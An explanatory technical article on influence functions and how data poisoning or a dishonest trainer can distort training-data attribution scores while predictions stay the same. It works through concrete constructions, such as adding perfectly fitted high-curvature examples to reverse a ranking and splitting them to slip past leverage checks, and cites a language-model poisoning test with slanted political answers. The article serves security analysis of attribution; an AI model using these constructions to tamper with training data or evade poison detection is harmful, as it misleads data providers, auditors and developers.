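# Influence functions under data poisoning: why accurate attribution is not secure attribution

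## What influence functions compute and why someone would distort them

Training data attribution methods trace a model's behaviour to individual training examples. Influence functions, among the oldest and best known of these methods, estimate how a trained model would have behaved if one example had been left out of its training data, without retraining the model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s to find observations that distorted a regression, often in datasets of a few dozen points. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into machine learning, where researchers have since used influence scores to explain predictions, find mislabelled data, value datasets and look for malicious examples.

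Several of those uses assign money or blame based on attribution scores, which gives people a reason to distort them. According to *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026), the attribution literature has rarely considered participants who manipulate their scores while keeping the model useful. Whether such a participant can succeed depends on what goes into a score.

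### The estimate, step by step

The direct way to measure a training example's effect on a model is to remove the example, retrain and compare the two models. The difference in their behaviour is the leave-one-out effect. Measuring it for each of n examples takes n + 1 complete training runs, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd's (2022) survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. Modern networks need many more runs, because even two runs on the same data can give different predictions.

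An influence function replaces the retraining with calculus on three quantities. The first is the training loss. L(z, θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits the example z, and training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimize the sum of these losses. The second is the gradient of an example's loss, ∇L(z, θ), which gives the rate at which that loss changes as each parameter increases. At the optimum, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, so the examples' pulls on the parameters cancel. The third is the Hessian, H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. It measures how tightly the data constrain the parameters in each direction. The tighter the constraint, the more a small shift from θ̂ in that direction raises the total loss.

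Now let the example zᵢ gradually lose its weight. As t runs from 0 to 1, let θ(t) be the parameters that minimise

Σⱼ L(zⱼ, θ) − t · L(zᵢ, θ).

At t = 0 this is ordinary training. At t = 1 the example is gone, and θ(1) is the model that retraining would produce. Because θ(t) is a minimum, the gradient there is zero:

Σⱼ ∇L(zⱼ, θ(t)) − t · ∇L(zᵢ, θ(t)) = 0.

This holds for every t, so the derivative of the left side with respect to t is also zero. At t = 0 that derivative gives

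H · dθ/dt − ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂) = 0, and hence dθ/dt = H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂).

This is the rate at which the parameters start to move as the example fades. The influence function assumes that they keep moving at the same rate until t = 1, so the expression doubles as the estimated change in the parameters on removal. The chain rule then carries the change over to any smooth quantity f computed from the model, such as its loss on a test example or its confidence in an answer:

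influence score of zᵢ on f = ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂).

For example, a model with one parameter that minimises the sum of half the squared distances to the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 has its optimum at their average, 4. The gradient of the last number's loss is 4 − 10 = −6, and each number adds 1 to the Hessian, so H = 5. The formula predicts that dropping the 10 will change the average by −6/5 = −1.2. The true change is −1.5, since the other four numbers average 2.5. The estimate is too small because H still includes the 10's own share of the curvature, which is one fifth of the total and is called its leverage.

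Koh and Liang identify two ways an example can get a large score, and both matter to anyone who wants to manufacture one. The model may fit the example badly, which makes the example's gradient large. Or the gradient may point in a direction where the rest of the data vary little, so the other examples do little to constrain the parameters in that direction.

The formula is impractical to compute directly for large models, because a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too large to invert. Koh and Liang instead used a known technique for multiplying a Hessian by a vector without constructing the Hessian. This let them solve approximately for H⁻¹∇f once per test example, then take one dot product per training example.

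### One sign and one scale

Papers on influence functions use different sign and normalisation conventions, so their scores are easy to misread. From here on, an influence score is the estimated change in a stated quantity when a training example is removed, and the Hessian is the sum over training examples. If the quantity is the loss on a test example, a positive score means the training example was helping, because removing it would raise the loss. If the quantity is the model's confidence in an answer, a training example that supported the answer has a negative score.

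Koh and Liang instead measured the effect of giving an example slightly more weight, and they averaged the Hessian over the n examples. Multiplying their score by −1/n gives the score defined here. Hammoudeh and Lowd also averaged the Hessian in their survey, but they scored the effect of removing an example and divided by n, so their score matches the one defined here.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that an influence score has no meaning until someone specifies the behaviour being measured, the change to the training data and how the model is updated in response. They tested this with logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, where the model has a single optimum and they could compute the effects accurately. Removing an example and reweighting it gave different rankings. The inverse-Hessian response was nearly uncorrelated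 with the effect of a single gradient step. Two methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong, and whoever chooses the specification has some control over the ranking even without cheating.

### What the formula assumes, and its relatives

The derivation assumes a smooth loss, a true optimum and a small change. Koh and Liang tested what happens when the first two assumptions fail. They first trained a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a kink, and the formula considerably overestimated the effect of removing examples. When they replaced the loss with a smooth approximation, the predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.95. They also trained a small convolutional network that had not converged after 500,000 iterations. Its Hessian was not positive definite, meaning that the loss did not curve upward in every direction, so they added a small constant to the Hessian's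 diagonal. The predicted and actual changes still correlated at 0.86 for the 100 most influential examples.

Hammoudeh and Lowd note that this constant, the damping term, is hard to tune because there may be no ground truth to tune it against. They also cite Bae and colleagues, who concluded that influence functions in deep networks approximate something closer to fine-tuning the finished model, with its predictions held roughly in place, than to retraining from scratch. The third assumption becomes less reliable when many examples are removed at once. Adding up individual scores tends to understate the effect of a coherent group, although it usually preserves the ranking of groups. Understating group effects is a drawback when detecting poisoning, because attackers often use groups of examples.

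Four related methods recur in the literature on attacks and defences:

- EK-FAC is an approximation of the Hessian that makes influence functions computable for large neural networks.
- TRAK linearises the trained model and compares gradients after projecting them at random into fewer dimensions. *Integrated Influence* (2025), which proposes a competing method, describes both TRAK and influence functions as approximations of the leave-one-out effect.
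- TracIn drops the Hessian. In its usual form it takes saved checkpoints from training, multiplies the learning rate at each by the dot product of the training and test gradients, and adds up the results. It therefore does not need the model to have reached an optimum.
- Data Shapley borrows a rule from cooperative game theory. It averages an example's marginal contribution over subsets of the training data, with every subset size counting equally. An exact answer can take up to 2ⁿ trained models, so practitioners estimate it by sampling.

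### Poisoning the predictions, poisoning the scores

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change the trained model or what someone computes from it. Outsiders can often tamper with training data easily. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how they can leave corrupted files on the web for data-harvesting bots, send them straight to a spam filter or chatbot that learns from its users, or join federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model, each on data that only it can see.

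The attacks in their survey aim to change the model's behaviour. A targeted attack changes it on particular inputs, and an untargeted attack damages the model's performance broadly. A backdoor attack teaches the model to misbehave whenever an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

Attackers can use influence functions themselves for this kind of attack. Koh and Liang differentiated the influence score with respect to the pixels of a training image to find the changes that would most harm one chosen test prediction. Their classifier, which separated dogs from fish, was a large pretrained network with only its last layer retrained, on 1,800 images. Before the attacks, it classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They attacked each of the 591 separately and flipped the predictions for 57% of them by making an invisible change to a single training image. Altering two training images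 flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

Poisoning that targets a model's predictions produces wrong outputs, which somebody may notice. An attacker who targets influence scores instead can distort them while every prediction stays correct. Checking the model's accuracy will not expose this attack, because the scores depend on gradients and curvature that the predictions alone do not determine. Whoever trains the model can also distort the scores without changing the data. They can choose different parameters, which changes all three factors in the formula.

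### Who gains from a false score

The most obvious motive for distorting influence scores is money. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which providers supply data to a developer in successive rounds. For each test example, the developer pays a fixed amount for each of the k most influential training examples. A provider's share of the total payment is the fraction of these top-k places, across all test examples, that its data fills. The number of places is fixed, so any extra money a dishonest provider receives comes out of the other providers' payments.

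This provider cannot see the other providers' data, the developer's test set, the model's internals or anyone's scores, and it may make only small changes to genuine data points. But most of the training data carries over from one round to the next, so the provider can apply what it learns from the last model to the next one. Wang and colleagues consider two versions of the provider, one that knows the general distribution of the data and the training procedure, and one that can only query the previous model.

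The market is hypothetical, but the proposal to pay people this way is real. Some researchers who build attribution methods are uneasy about it. The ethics statement of *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) advises caution in using such estimates to allocate compensation or to assess copyright infringement.

A trainer who has to answer for a model's errors would have a motive to distort influence scores that reveal the source of those errors. Koh and Liang used influence scores to trace such errors to the training data. They trained a model on data from about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children under ten. Three of the remaining four had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. Its coefficients did not make the cause obvious, since 14 of the 127 features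 had larger ones than the indicator for being a child. But for a misjudged child, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next example.

Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, study a trainer who distorts influence scores by swapping the honestly trained model for another of similar accuracy that yields the desired scores. The training data and test set are fixed, and influence is calculated honestly. They write that the trainer may collude with data sellers to move certain examples to the top of the ranking, or may want to make a later model less fair when its developers rely on the scores to correct for bias.

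Inventing the scores would be easier but riskier. Genuine scores follow a formula, and Yadav and colleagues show that an auditor who can submit test examples could expose invented ones by checking the rank of the matrix of scores. The number of queries this takes grows only in proportion to the number of input features. A substituted model passes the check because its scores do follow the formula.

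When influence estimates are used to trace attacks, an attacker who wants to stay hidden has a reason to distort them. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) gives the example of a retailer who corrupts a spam filter's training data so that it blocks a competitor's emails. If the retailer can plant only a few examples, perhaps 1% of the data, those examples must strongly influence the predictions it wants to change. Hammoudeh and Lowd's defence therefore looks for test examples whose predictions depend on an unusual number of highly influential training examples, then deletes those training examples.

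The saboteur's planted examples must therefore change the model's answer on the target, leave its performance on clean data essentially unchanged, and score low enough to look unimportant to whoever traces them. The influence formula makes the last requirement easier to meet, because once a model fits an example confidently, the gradient of that example's loss is small, and its score tends to be small too. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that, as a result, gradient-based methods can overlook whole groups of examples that drive a prediction. They rescaled the gradients to correct for this, then tested the correction against an adaptive attacker, who designs the poison with knowledge of the defence.

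## How accuracy is tested, and what a security test would ask instead

Researchers usually judge attribution methods by attribution accuracy, meaning how well the scores predict what happens when a model is retrained on honest data. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) divides the usual tests into general ones, which compare scores with retraining, and ones tied to an application, such as finding mislabelled examples. The general tests matter most here because people cite them as evidence that a method's scores are right.

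### Testing scores against retraining

The oldest test correlates influence scores with leave-one-out effects, measured for many training examples as changes in the loss on one test example. Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired values follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only their rankings. The best possible result is 1, and 0 means no relation. When Koh and Liang ran this test on a logistic regression for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

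Removing one example from a large dataset often changes the model too little to measure, so evaluators also remove groups. Let F_q(S) be the loss on test example q after training on the dataset S, averaged over random seeds. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) expresses the effect of a group A as a difference between two values of such a function. With the sign used here, the effect of removing A from the full dataset D is F_q(D∖A) − F_q(D). Most methods predict it by adding the scores of the examples in A.

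That sum can be wrong when examples overlap. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) checked influence scores for a model with 67 million parameters by training 270 language models with different groups of sentences removed. It warns that the scores may miss redundancy, where removing a whole group has an effect but removing any one sentence does not. It also cautions that the check does not show that the scores predict the size of an effect.

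The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, has become a standard test, according to Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. The evaluator draws M subsets of the training data at random, all of the same size, and retrains on each one, usually several times with different seeds. If sᵢ(q) is the influence score of example i on the loss for q, the method's prediction for a subset S is the sum of the scores of the examples that S leaves out:

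g_q(S) = Σ sᵢ(q), over all i not in S.

The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predictions and results across the M subsets, averaged over Q test examples:

LDS = (1/Q) Σ_q Spearman( g_q(S₁), …, g_q(S_M) ; F_q(S₁), …, F_q(S_M) ).

The test takes a lot of compute. *Daunce* (2025), which proposes an attribution method, used 2,000 subsets, each containing half the training data, and averaged over 10,000 validation examples.

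Even a perfect method would score below 1, because an evaluator can only estimate F_q(S) from a few noisy training runs. Vary and colleagues show that with k runs per subset, the measured Pearson correlation equals the true one divided by √(1 + ν/k), where ν is the variance caused by random seeds divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they estimated ν at 3.43 for the median test example, so a perfect method would score about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For two language tasks, ν was much smaller, at 0.19 and 0.39.

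None of these tests includes an adversary. The evaluator removes training examples but never rewrites them to change their scores, and averages the results over test examples, removals and seeds. This averaging can hide the narrow targets that attackers care about. In an evaluation the size of the one for *Daunce*, an attacker who turned the correlation for a single test example from 1 to −1 would lower the LDS by only 0.0002. Similarly, if ten planted examples work together, a random half of the data leaves out all ten about once in 1,024 draws, so an evaluator using 2,000 subsets would expect to see the model without the whole group about twice.

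The brittleness test is a little closer to an attack. As *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes it, the evaluator counts how many of the most influential training examples must be removed before the model changes its prediction on a given input. The removals are deliberate, but the evaluator chooses them using scores computed from unpoisoned data.

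### How accurate the scores are on honest data

Influence functions do well in these tests when the model is simple, but their results for neural networks have been much less consistent. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) trained networks of increasing size on MNIST with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. For the test image with the highest loss, they compared the influence scores of the 40 highest-scoring training images with the results of retraining. The Spearman correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters, 0.51 for one with 44,000 and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. Without weight decay, the smallest network's correlation fell to 0.35. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images they tested.

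Retraining was an unreliable way to check influence estimates in the ImageNet experiment. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more passes through the complete training data, the loss on one of the two test images changed by 0.679. Extra training alone could therefore hide the effect of removing one image.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the poor match to five sources:

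- Retraining from scratch can reach a different optimum from retraining that starts at the finished model.
- The damping term holds the estimated parameters close to their old values.
- Developers usually stop training before the network converges, so retraining also picks up the effect of training for longer.
- The influence function replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Practical methods solve only approximately for the product with the inverse Hessian.

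The straight-line approximation and the approximate solution contributed least in their experiments. The larger gaps arose because influence functions have a target of their own, which Bae and colleagues named the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It gives the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σⱼ Dⱼ(θ, θ̂) − (1/n) L(zᵢ, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̂‖².

Dⱼ measures how far the prediction on training example j has moved from the finished model's prediction. The middle term pushes the model to fit zᵢ worse, and the last term, where λ is the damping constant, keeps the parameters near θ̂. For a network with two hidden layers trained on part of MNIST, influence scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.01 with the effects of retraining from scratch and 0.99 with those of the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the correlations were −0.06 and 0.76. Each comparison used only 20 removals,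 so the values are rough, but the gap is large.

Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF can stand in for retraining in tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. That substitution would not help a data provider whose contract promised payment for leave-one-out effects. An accuracy figure is meaningful only relative to a stated target, as Li and colleagues argued about influence scores in general.

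Scores can also change even when the training data stay the same. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on part of MNIST in two ways that differed only in the order of two images of the same digit. One of the images got a high score when the network saw it early and a much lower score when the network saw it later. They found this kind of inconsistency in influence functions, TRAK and TracIn.

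Averaging over many runs does not fully solve the problem. Panda and colleagues imagine two training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the second raises it by 1%, but only in a tenth of runs. The average effects are equal, but a developer who trains once would rather remove the first, while one who trains many times and keeps the best model would rather remove the second.

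Their own method, f-INE, treats influence as a hypothesis test. During a single training run, it measures how similar the test example's gradient is to the gradients of batches with and without the data in question. The more easily a statistical test can distinguish the two sets of measurements, the greater the influence. To test f-INE on poisoned data, Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with slanted answers about Joe Biden to the fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model. The top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of these examples, compared with 44% for LESS, a variant of TracIn. Nobody had reworked the slanted answers to evade f-INE, so its performance against an adaptive attack remains unknown.

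To save computation, people often calculate influence in language models from only some of the layers. Earlier research favoured the embedding layers, which turn words into vectors at the start of the network. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, found that the middle attention layers gave better estimates. They corrupted part of the training data, removed the 30% of examples that scored worst and measured the model's accuracy after retraining. This test shows which layers help to find bad data, but a method can do that well without accurately predicting the effect of removing each example.

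Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the training examples that influence functions rank highest contain what the model learned from them. They trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction. For cases that only the first model got right, they checked whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences. The models were similar to GPT-2 and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of text. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but did not always have the chosen property.

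Predictions matched results least well when researchers used the scores to change the training data. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions it cannot answer reliably. In four open-weight language models of one to seven billion parameters, they ranked the fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on abstention. They then deleted examples from either end of the ranking, or doubled their weight, and retrained with the data in the same order. These changes affected 2.5% of the data. The results were unstable and sometimes went in the opposite direction from the prediction. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern.

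Rewriting the selected examples worked much better than deleting them. When Luo and colleagues kept the instructions but replaced the answers, abstention rose or fell as they intended, and the effect was larger than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples. This is a problem for security because a poisoner can use the scores to choose which examples to rewrite, even if the scores poorly predict the effect of deleting an example.

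### An average case and a worst case

For a fixed unpoisoned dataset and training procedure, attribution accuracy is the average agreement between the attribution scores and a fixed target, such as the leave-one-out effect or the loss after training on a subset. The average is over test examples, removals and training seeds that the evaluator samples. The LDS is one version of this average.

Attribution security needs a different kind of definition. Cryptographers define the security of a cipher through a game between a defender and an adversary, and the same approach works here:

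1. The defender fixes the training procedure, the attribution method and the way the scores will be used, for example in a payment rule.
2. The adversary learns whatever the threat model allows, then takes one of the permitted actions. A data provider might be able to alter up to 1% of the training examples, while a dishonest trainer might choose the model's parameters.
3. The defender computes the scores and checks a stealth constraint, such as test accuracy within half a percentage point of the honest model's.
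4. An adversary who fails the check gains nothing. Otherwise, the gain is the adversary's payoff minus the payoff from behaving honestly.

The measure of insecurity is the largest gain the adversary can expect:

G* = max E[ u(a) − u(honest) ], over all permitted strategies a that satisfy the stealth constraint.

The payoff u measures what the adversary wants, such as a bigger compensation share or a lower rank for a planted example. The expectation E averages over what the adversary does not control, such as the training seed. A strategy is a rule for turning what the adversary knows into an action, so giving the adversary more knowledge or more options cannot reduce G*. A method is more secure when its G* is smaller.

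Panda and colleagues adapted the mathematics behind f-INE from differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one record can affect an output. That guarantee must hold for every pair of datasets that differ in one record, whereas f-INE measures influence only for the dataset at hand. Attribution security also requires a worst-case guarantee, but only over the actions that the threat model permits.

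| | Attribution accuracy | Attribution security |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Honest and fixed | Anything the adversary can produce within the rules |
| Source of the changes | The evaluator, usually at random | The adversary, in search of the largest gain |
| Final figure | Average agreement with the target | Largest expected gain |
| Result of one experiment | An estimate of the average | A lower bound on the largest gain |

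The bottom row matters when reading published results. A successful attack shows that a method is insecure by at least the amount the attacker gained, but a failed attack shows much less, since a more skilful attacker might have succeeded. Only a proof, or certificate, can put an upper limit on the gain.

A perfectly accurate method can still be insecure. Suppose five people each supplied one number to the earlier model, which finds the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. A developer pays them in proportion to how far the average would move without their number. The true movement is (average − number)/4, and the influence function estimates it as (average − number)/5. The two sets of values correlate perfectly and lead to the same payments. The person who supplied the 4 earns nothing, because removing it leaves the average at 4.

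Now suppose this person can lie, as long as the lie moves the average by no more than 1. They can then report any number from −1 to 9, and −1 earns the most. It lowers the average to 3. The distances of 1, 2, 3, −1 and 10 from that average are 2, 1, 0, 4 and 7. The liar therefore collects 4/14 of the money, or about 29%, even though the influence scores still correlate perfectly with retraining.

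### Three kinds of failure

The lie in this example changed the true effects, and the estimator still measured them correctly. Separating the ways an attack can change a score shows how much a better estimator could help.

Let t₀ be an example's true effect if everyone had been honest, and tₐ its true effect after the attack. Let pₐ be the effect that a perfect estimator would calculate from the model and records it receives, and sₐ the score that the real estimator produces. The total distortion then splits into three parts:

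sₐ − t₀ = (sₐ − pₐ) + (tₐ − t₀) + (pₐ − tₐ).

The parts are, in order, estimator error, changed effects and forged inputs. Only estimator error depends on sₐ, so a perfect estimator would reduce that part to zero but leave the other two unchanged under the same attack.

Estimator error arises when the attacker finds data that the approximation handles badly. Influence functions ignore leverage, so an attacker can look for examples where this omission causes large errors. Rescaled influence functions address this weakness by correcting for leverage. But the correction has to work on data the attacker has chosen, and a high linear datamodeling score (LDS) on unpoisoned data does not guarantee that it will.

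The model determines how large an effect poisoned data can have. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that in ordinary least-squares regression, which minimises the average squared error, a single outlier can move the fitted parameters without limit. An exact estimator would correctly assign that outlier an enormous influence. Statisticians addressed the problem by changing the regression to minimise the median squared error instead of the average, which lets the parameters withstand outliers in up to half of the data.

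A provider who collects better data also becomes more influential, so a change in true effects is not always an attack. A security test therefore needs a definition of honest behaviour before it can measure what someone gained by departing from it.

An estimator can work correctly and still give misleading attributions if its inputs are forged. The dishonest trainer in Yadav and colleagues' work substitutes a model chosen for the influence scores it produces. Someone could also forge the checkpoints that TracIn uses, or the records of who supplied which example. An auditor could get around a substituted model by retraining from genuine data, but would still credit the wrong provider if the ownership records were false. The remedy is evidence of where the data and the model came from.

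### What a security evaluation should report

A method that gave every example the same score would be completely secure, because nobody could gain from it, and it would also be useless. One number is therefore not enough. A security evaluation should report four things:

- The gain, in units the adversary cares about, such as compensation share or rank. It should appear next to the payoff from honest behaviour and the normal variation between training runs, since a lucky seed can look like a successful attack. The largest gain matters as well as the average, especially if the adversary can choose which test example to target.
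- The cost in accuracy. An attack may lower the model's test accuracy, which affects whether anyone notices it. A defence may lower attribution accuracy on honest data, which affects whether it is worth using.
- The adversary's knowledge and permitted actions. A provider who can only query last year's model is much weaker than a trainer who can choose this year's parameters. The same gain is more worrying when the weaker adversary achieves it.
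- The results of adaptive attacks. The evaluation should also state how much computation and how many attempts the attacker had, because a defence that survives ten attempts may not survive a thousand.

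## How a poisoned example changes the scores while predictions stay the same

An influence score multiplies the gradient of the measured quantity, the inverse Hessian, and the gradient of one training example's loss, all evaluated at the trained parameters. A poisoned example can change another example's score by changing any of these three terms. Most of these changes also affect the model's predictions, but a change to the Hessian does not have to.

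### Where an added example enters the formula

Suppose someone adds an example z* to the training data. The score of an existing example zᵢ on a quantity f can change in four places:

- The parameters θ̂ move if z* has a gradient at θ̂, because the gradients of all the examples must add up to zero at the optimum. If the model already fits z* perfectly, its gradient is zero and the sum stays balanced. With a convex loss, where any minimum is the best one, θ̂ is then still the right answer.
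- The test gradient ∇f(θ̂) does not contain z*, so it changes only if the parameters move.
- The training gradient ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂) does not contain z* either, and it too changes only with the parameters.
- The Hessian H is a sum over all the training examples, so z* adds its own second derivatives even if the parameters stay where they are.

Ordinary data poisoning changes the model's parameters. Koh and Liang, for example, could flip several test predictions at once by altering a single training image. An attacker who wants every prediction to stay the same can change only the Hessian, by adding an example that the model already fits but that tightly constrains the parameters in some direction.

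### The update for one added example

Linear regression shows this exactly. If the loss is half the squared error and r is the prediction minus the target, an example with input x has the gradient r·x and adds xxᵀ to the Hessian. The Hessian therefore depends only on the inputs, not on the targets.

Adding an example with input u changes the Hessian from H to H + uuᵀ. To find the new inverse, let v be the solution of (H + uuᵀ)v = w for some vector w. Rearranging gives

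v = H⁻¹w − H⁻¹u (uᵀv).

The only unknown on the right is the number uᵀv. Multiplying both sides by uᵀ and solving gives uᵀv = uᵀH⁻¹w / (1 + uᵀH⁻¹u). Putting that back in gives the Sherman–Morrison formula:

(H + uuᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ − (H⁻¹u uᵀH⁻¹) / (1 + uᵀH⁻¹u).

If the model already fits the new example, no gradient changes. Writing gᵢ for the gradient of example i, its score moves from sᵢ to

sᵢ − (∇fᵀH⁻¹u)(uᵀH⁻¹gᵢ) / (1 + uᵀH⁻¹u).

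The new example therefore changes a score only if its input has a nonzero inner product, weighted by H⁻¹, with both the test gradient and the gradient of example i. An attacker can choose the input to change some scores and leave others the same.

The same formula gives the new example's leverage, which is the share of the curvature in its own direction that it supplies:

h = uᵀ(H + uuᵀ)⁻¹u = a / (1 + a), where a = uᵀH⁻¹u.

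Leverage in linear regression depends only on the inputs, so an example can have high leverage even when the model fits it perfectly. Without a penalty on large parameters, the leverages of all the examples add up to the number of parameters, so adding an example reduces the total leverage of the others by the amount the new example has.

### A reversed ranking with identical predictions

Take a model with two parameters and four training examples. A and B both have the input (1,0), with targets 1.4 and 0.6. C and D both have the input (0,1), with targets 1.2 and 0.8. The best fit predicts the average target for each input, so the parameters are (1,1). Each diagonal entry of the Hessian is 2, and the other entries are zero.

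Let f be the prediction at the input (1,1), whose gradient is also (1,1). The model predicts 1 for A, so its residual is −0.4 and its influence score is −0.4/2 = −0.2. The same calculation gives C a score of −0.1. Both examples raise the prediction, and A raises it more than C does.

Now an attacker adds E, with the input (2,0) and the target 2. The model already predicts 2 for that input, so the parameters stay at (1,1) and no predictions change. But E raises the first diagonal entry of the Hessian from 2 to 6. A's score shrinks to −0.4/6, or about −0.067, while C's remains −0.1, so C now ranks above A.

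Retraining confirms the new order. Before the attack, removing A lowers the prediction by 0.4 and removing C lowers it by 0.2. After E is added, removing A lowers it by only 0.08, because E keeps the first parameter from changing much. Removing C still lowers it by 0.2. The estimator gets the sizes wrong but ranks A and C correctly both times, so the ranking changed because E changed the actual effects, not because of estimator error. A developer who paid for the single example that most raised this prediction would now pay C's owner instead of A's.

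E's own score is zero for any measured quantity, because its gradient is zero. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, write the least-squares score as a leverage-like term multiplied by a residual, so a zero residual makes the score zero however high the leverage is. E's leverage is 2/3, and adding E lowered the leverage of A and B from 1/2 to 1/6 each. Someone looking for poison among the examples with large errors or high influence scores would miss E.

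A check for high leverage would find E, but an attacker can avoid this check too by replacing E with four examples that each have input (1,0) and target 1. Together they add the same curvature as E, but each has a leverage of only 1/6.

The attack works even if the attacker knows the model's prediction only approximately. If E's target is 2.1 instead of 2, the first parameter moves to 1.033 and A's score becomes −0.061, which is still smaller in magnitude than C's. A data provider could estimate the prediction closely enough by querying the previous round's model, as long as the new round's data are similar.

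The attack can also enlarge a score. Suppose the attacker adds F, with input (2,−1) and target 1, instead of E. The model again predicts the target correctly. C's score grows in magnitude from −0.1 to −0.114, even though the true effect of removing C has not changed.

| Training data | A: influence score | A: retraining | C: influence score | C: retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
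| With E added | −0.067 | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| With F added | −0.143 | −0.182 | −0.114 | −0.2 |

With F in the data, the estimator also gets the ranking wrong. Retraining puts C ahead of A, but the influence scores still put A first. A perfectly fitted example can therefore both change the true effects and introduce errors into the estimates.

The trick is harder with classifiers, but still possible. In logistic regression, which predicts a probability p that the label is 1, an example's gradient is (p − y)x and its contribution to the Hessian is p(1 − p)xxᵀ. An example that the model classifies with 99% confidence has a small gradient, but it also adds only about 4% as much curvature as an example with p = 0.5 and an input of the same length. An attacker can instead add two copies of an input for which p is 0.5, one labelled 0 and the other 1. Their gradients cancel exactly, so the predictions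 stay the same, but together they add half of xxᵀ to the Hessian. Unlike E, each member of the pair can have a nonzero score.

### When the estimator misses a large effect

Conversely, an example can have a large effect on the predictions and a small influence score. For example, a model could have one parameter, the slope of a line through the origin. Nine training examples have x = 1 and y = 1, and a tenth has x = 9 and y = 0. The Hessian is 9 + 81 = 90 and the fitted slope is 0.1. Removing the tenth example raises the slope by 0.9, to 1.

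The influence function predicts a tenth of that. The tenth example's residual is 0.9, so its gradient is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and dividing by H = 90 gives 0.09. The estimate is low because the tenth example supplies 81 of the 90 in H, which gives it a leverage of 0.9.

Moving the example further out widens the gap between its influence score and its true effect. In this setup, an example with y = 0 and leverage h lowers the slope by h, but its influence score is h(1 − h). The score peaks at 0.25 when x is 3 and the true effect is 0.5. At x = 30, the true effect is 0.99 and the score is below 0.01. Flagging examples whose scores exceed a fixed threshold may therefore miss the most damaging ones.

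The tenth example still ranks first here because its score is nine times as large as each of the others, although its true effect is 89 times as large. In other datasets, the wrong example can rank first, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved for linear regression in *Most Influential Subset Selection*. In their construction, only two examples carry errors, and as long as the two differ in leverage, some ratio between the errors makes the influence function rank the wrong one first. They warn that scores can correlate well with true effects overall and still mislead about extreme examples, which are the ones an attacker would supply.

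### Rescaled influence functions

The remedy for a single example is simple. Removing an example with input x and leverage h changes the Hessian to H − xxᵀ, and the Sherman–Morrison formula with the sign reversed gives

(H − xxᵀ)⁻¹x = H⁻¹x / (1 − h).

Dividing the influence score by 1 − h therefore accounts for the missing curvature. In the slope example, this gives 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, which is exactly the result from retraining. The same correction works for every influence score in the table above.

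This correction is a Newton step, a standard optimisation step that moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss at the current point. The loss in linear regression is quadratic, so one step reaches the retrained model. In logistic regression the curvature changes, so the step is only approximate, though statisticians have known since 1981 that it is very accurate.

A Newton step for removing a group of examples needs the inverse of the Hessian without that group, which has to be computed again for every group. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, avoid this by taking a Newton step for each example separately and adding the results. In linear and logistic regression, an example's rescaled influence is its ordinary influence divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. For logistic regression, h = p(1 − p)xᵀH⁻¹x.

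The correction matters most when a model has many parameters for each training example, because average leverage is then high. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) tested the correction in *Newfluence* on synthetic logistic regressions with twice as many features as examples. With a weak penalty on large parameters, the average leverage was about 0.69. Ordinary influence scores misordered about 6% of pairs of training examples, while the corrected scores misordered almost none. With a strong penalty, the average leverage fell to about 0.05 and both methods ranked the examples perfectly.

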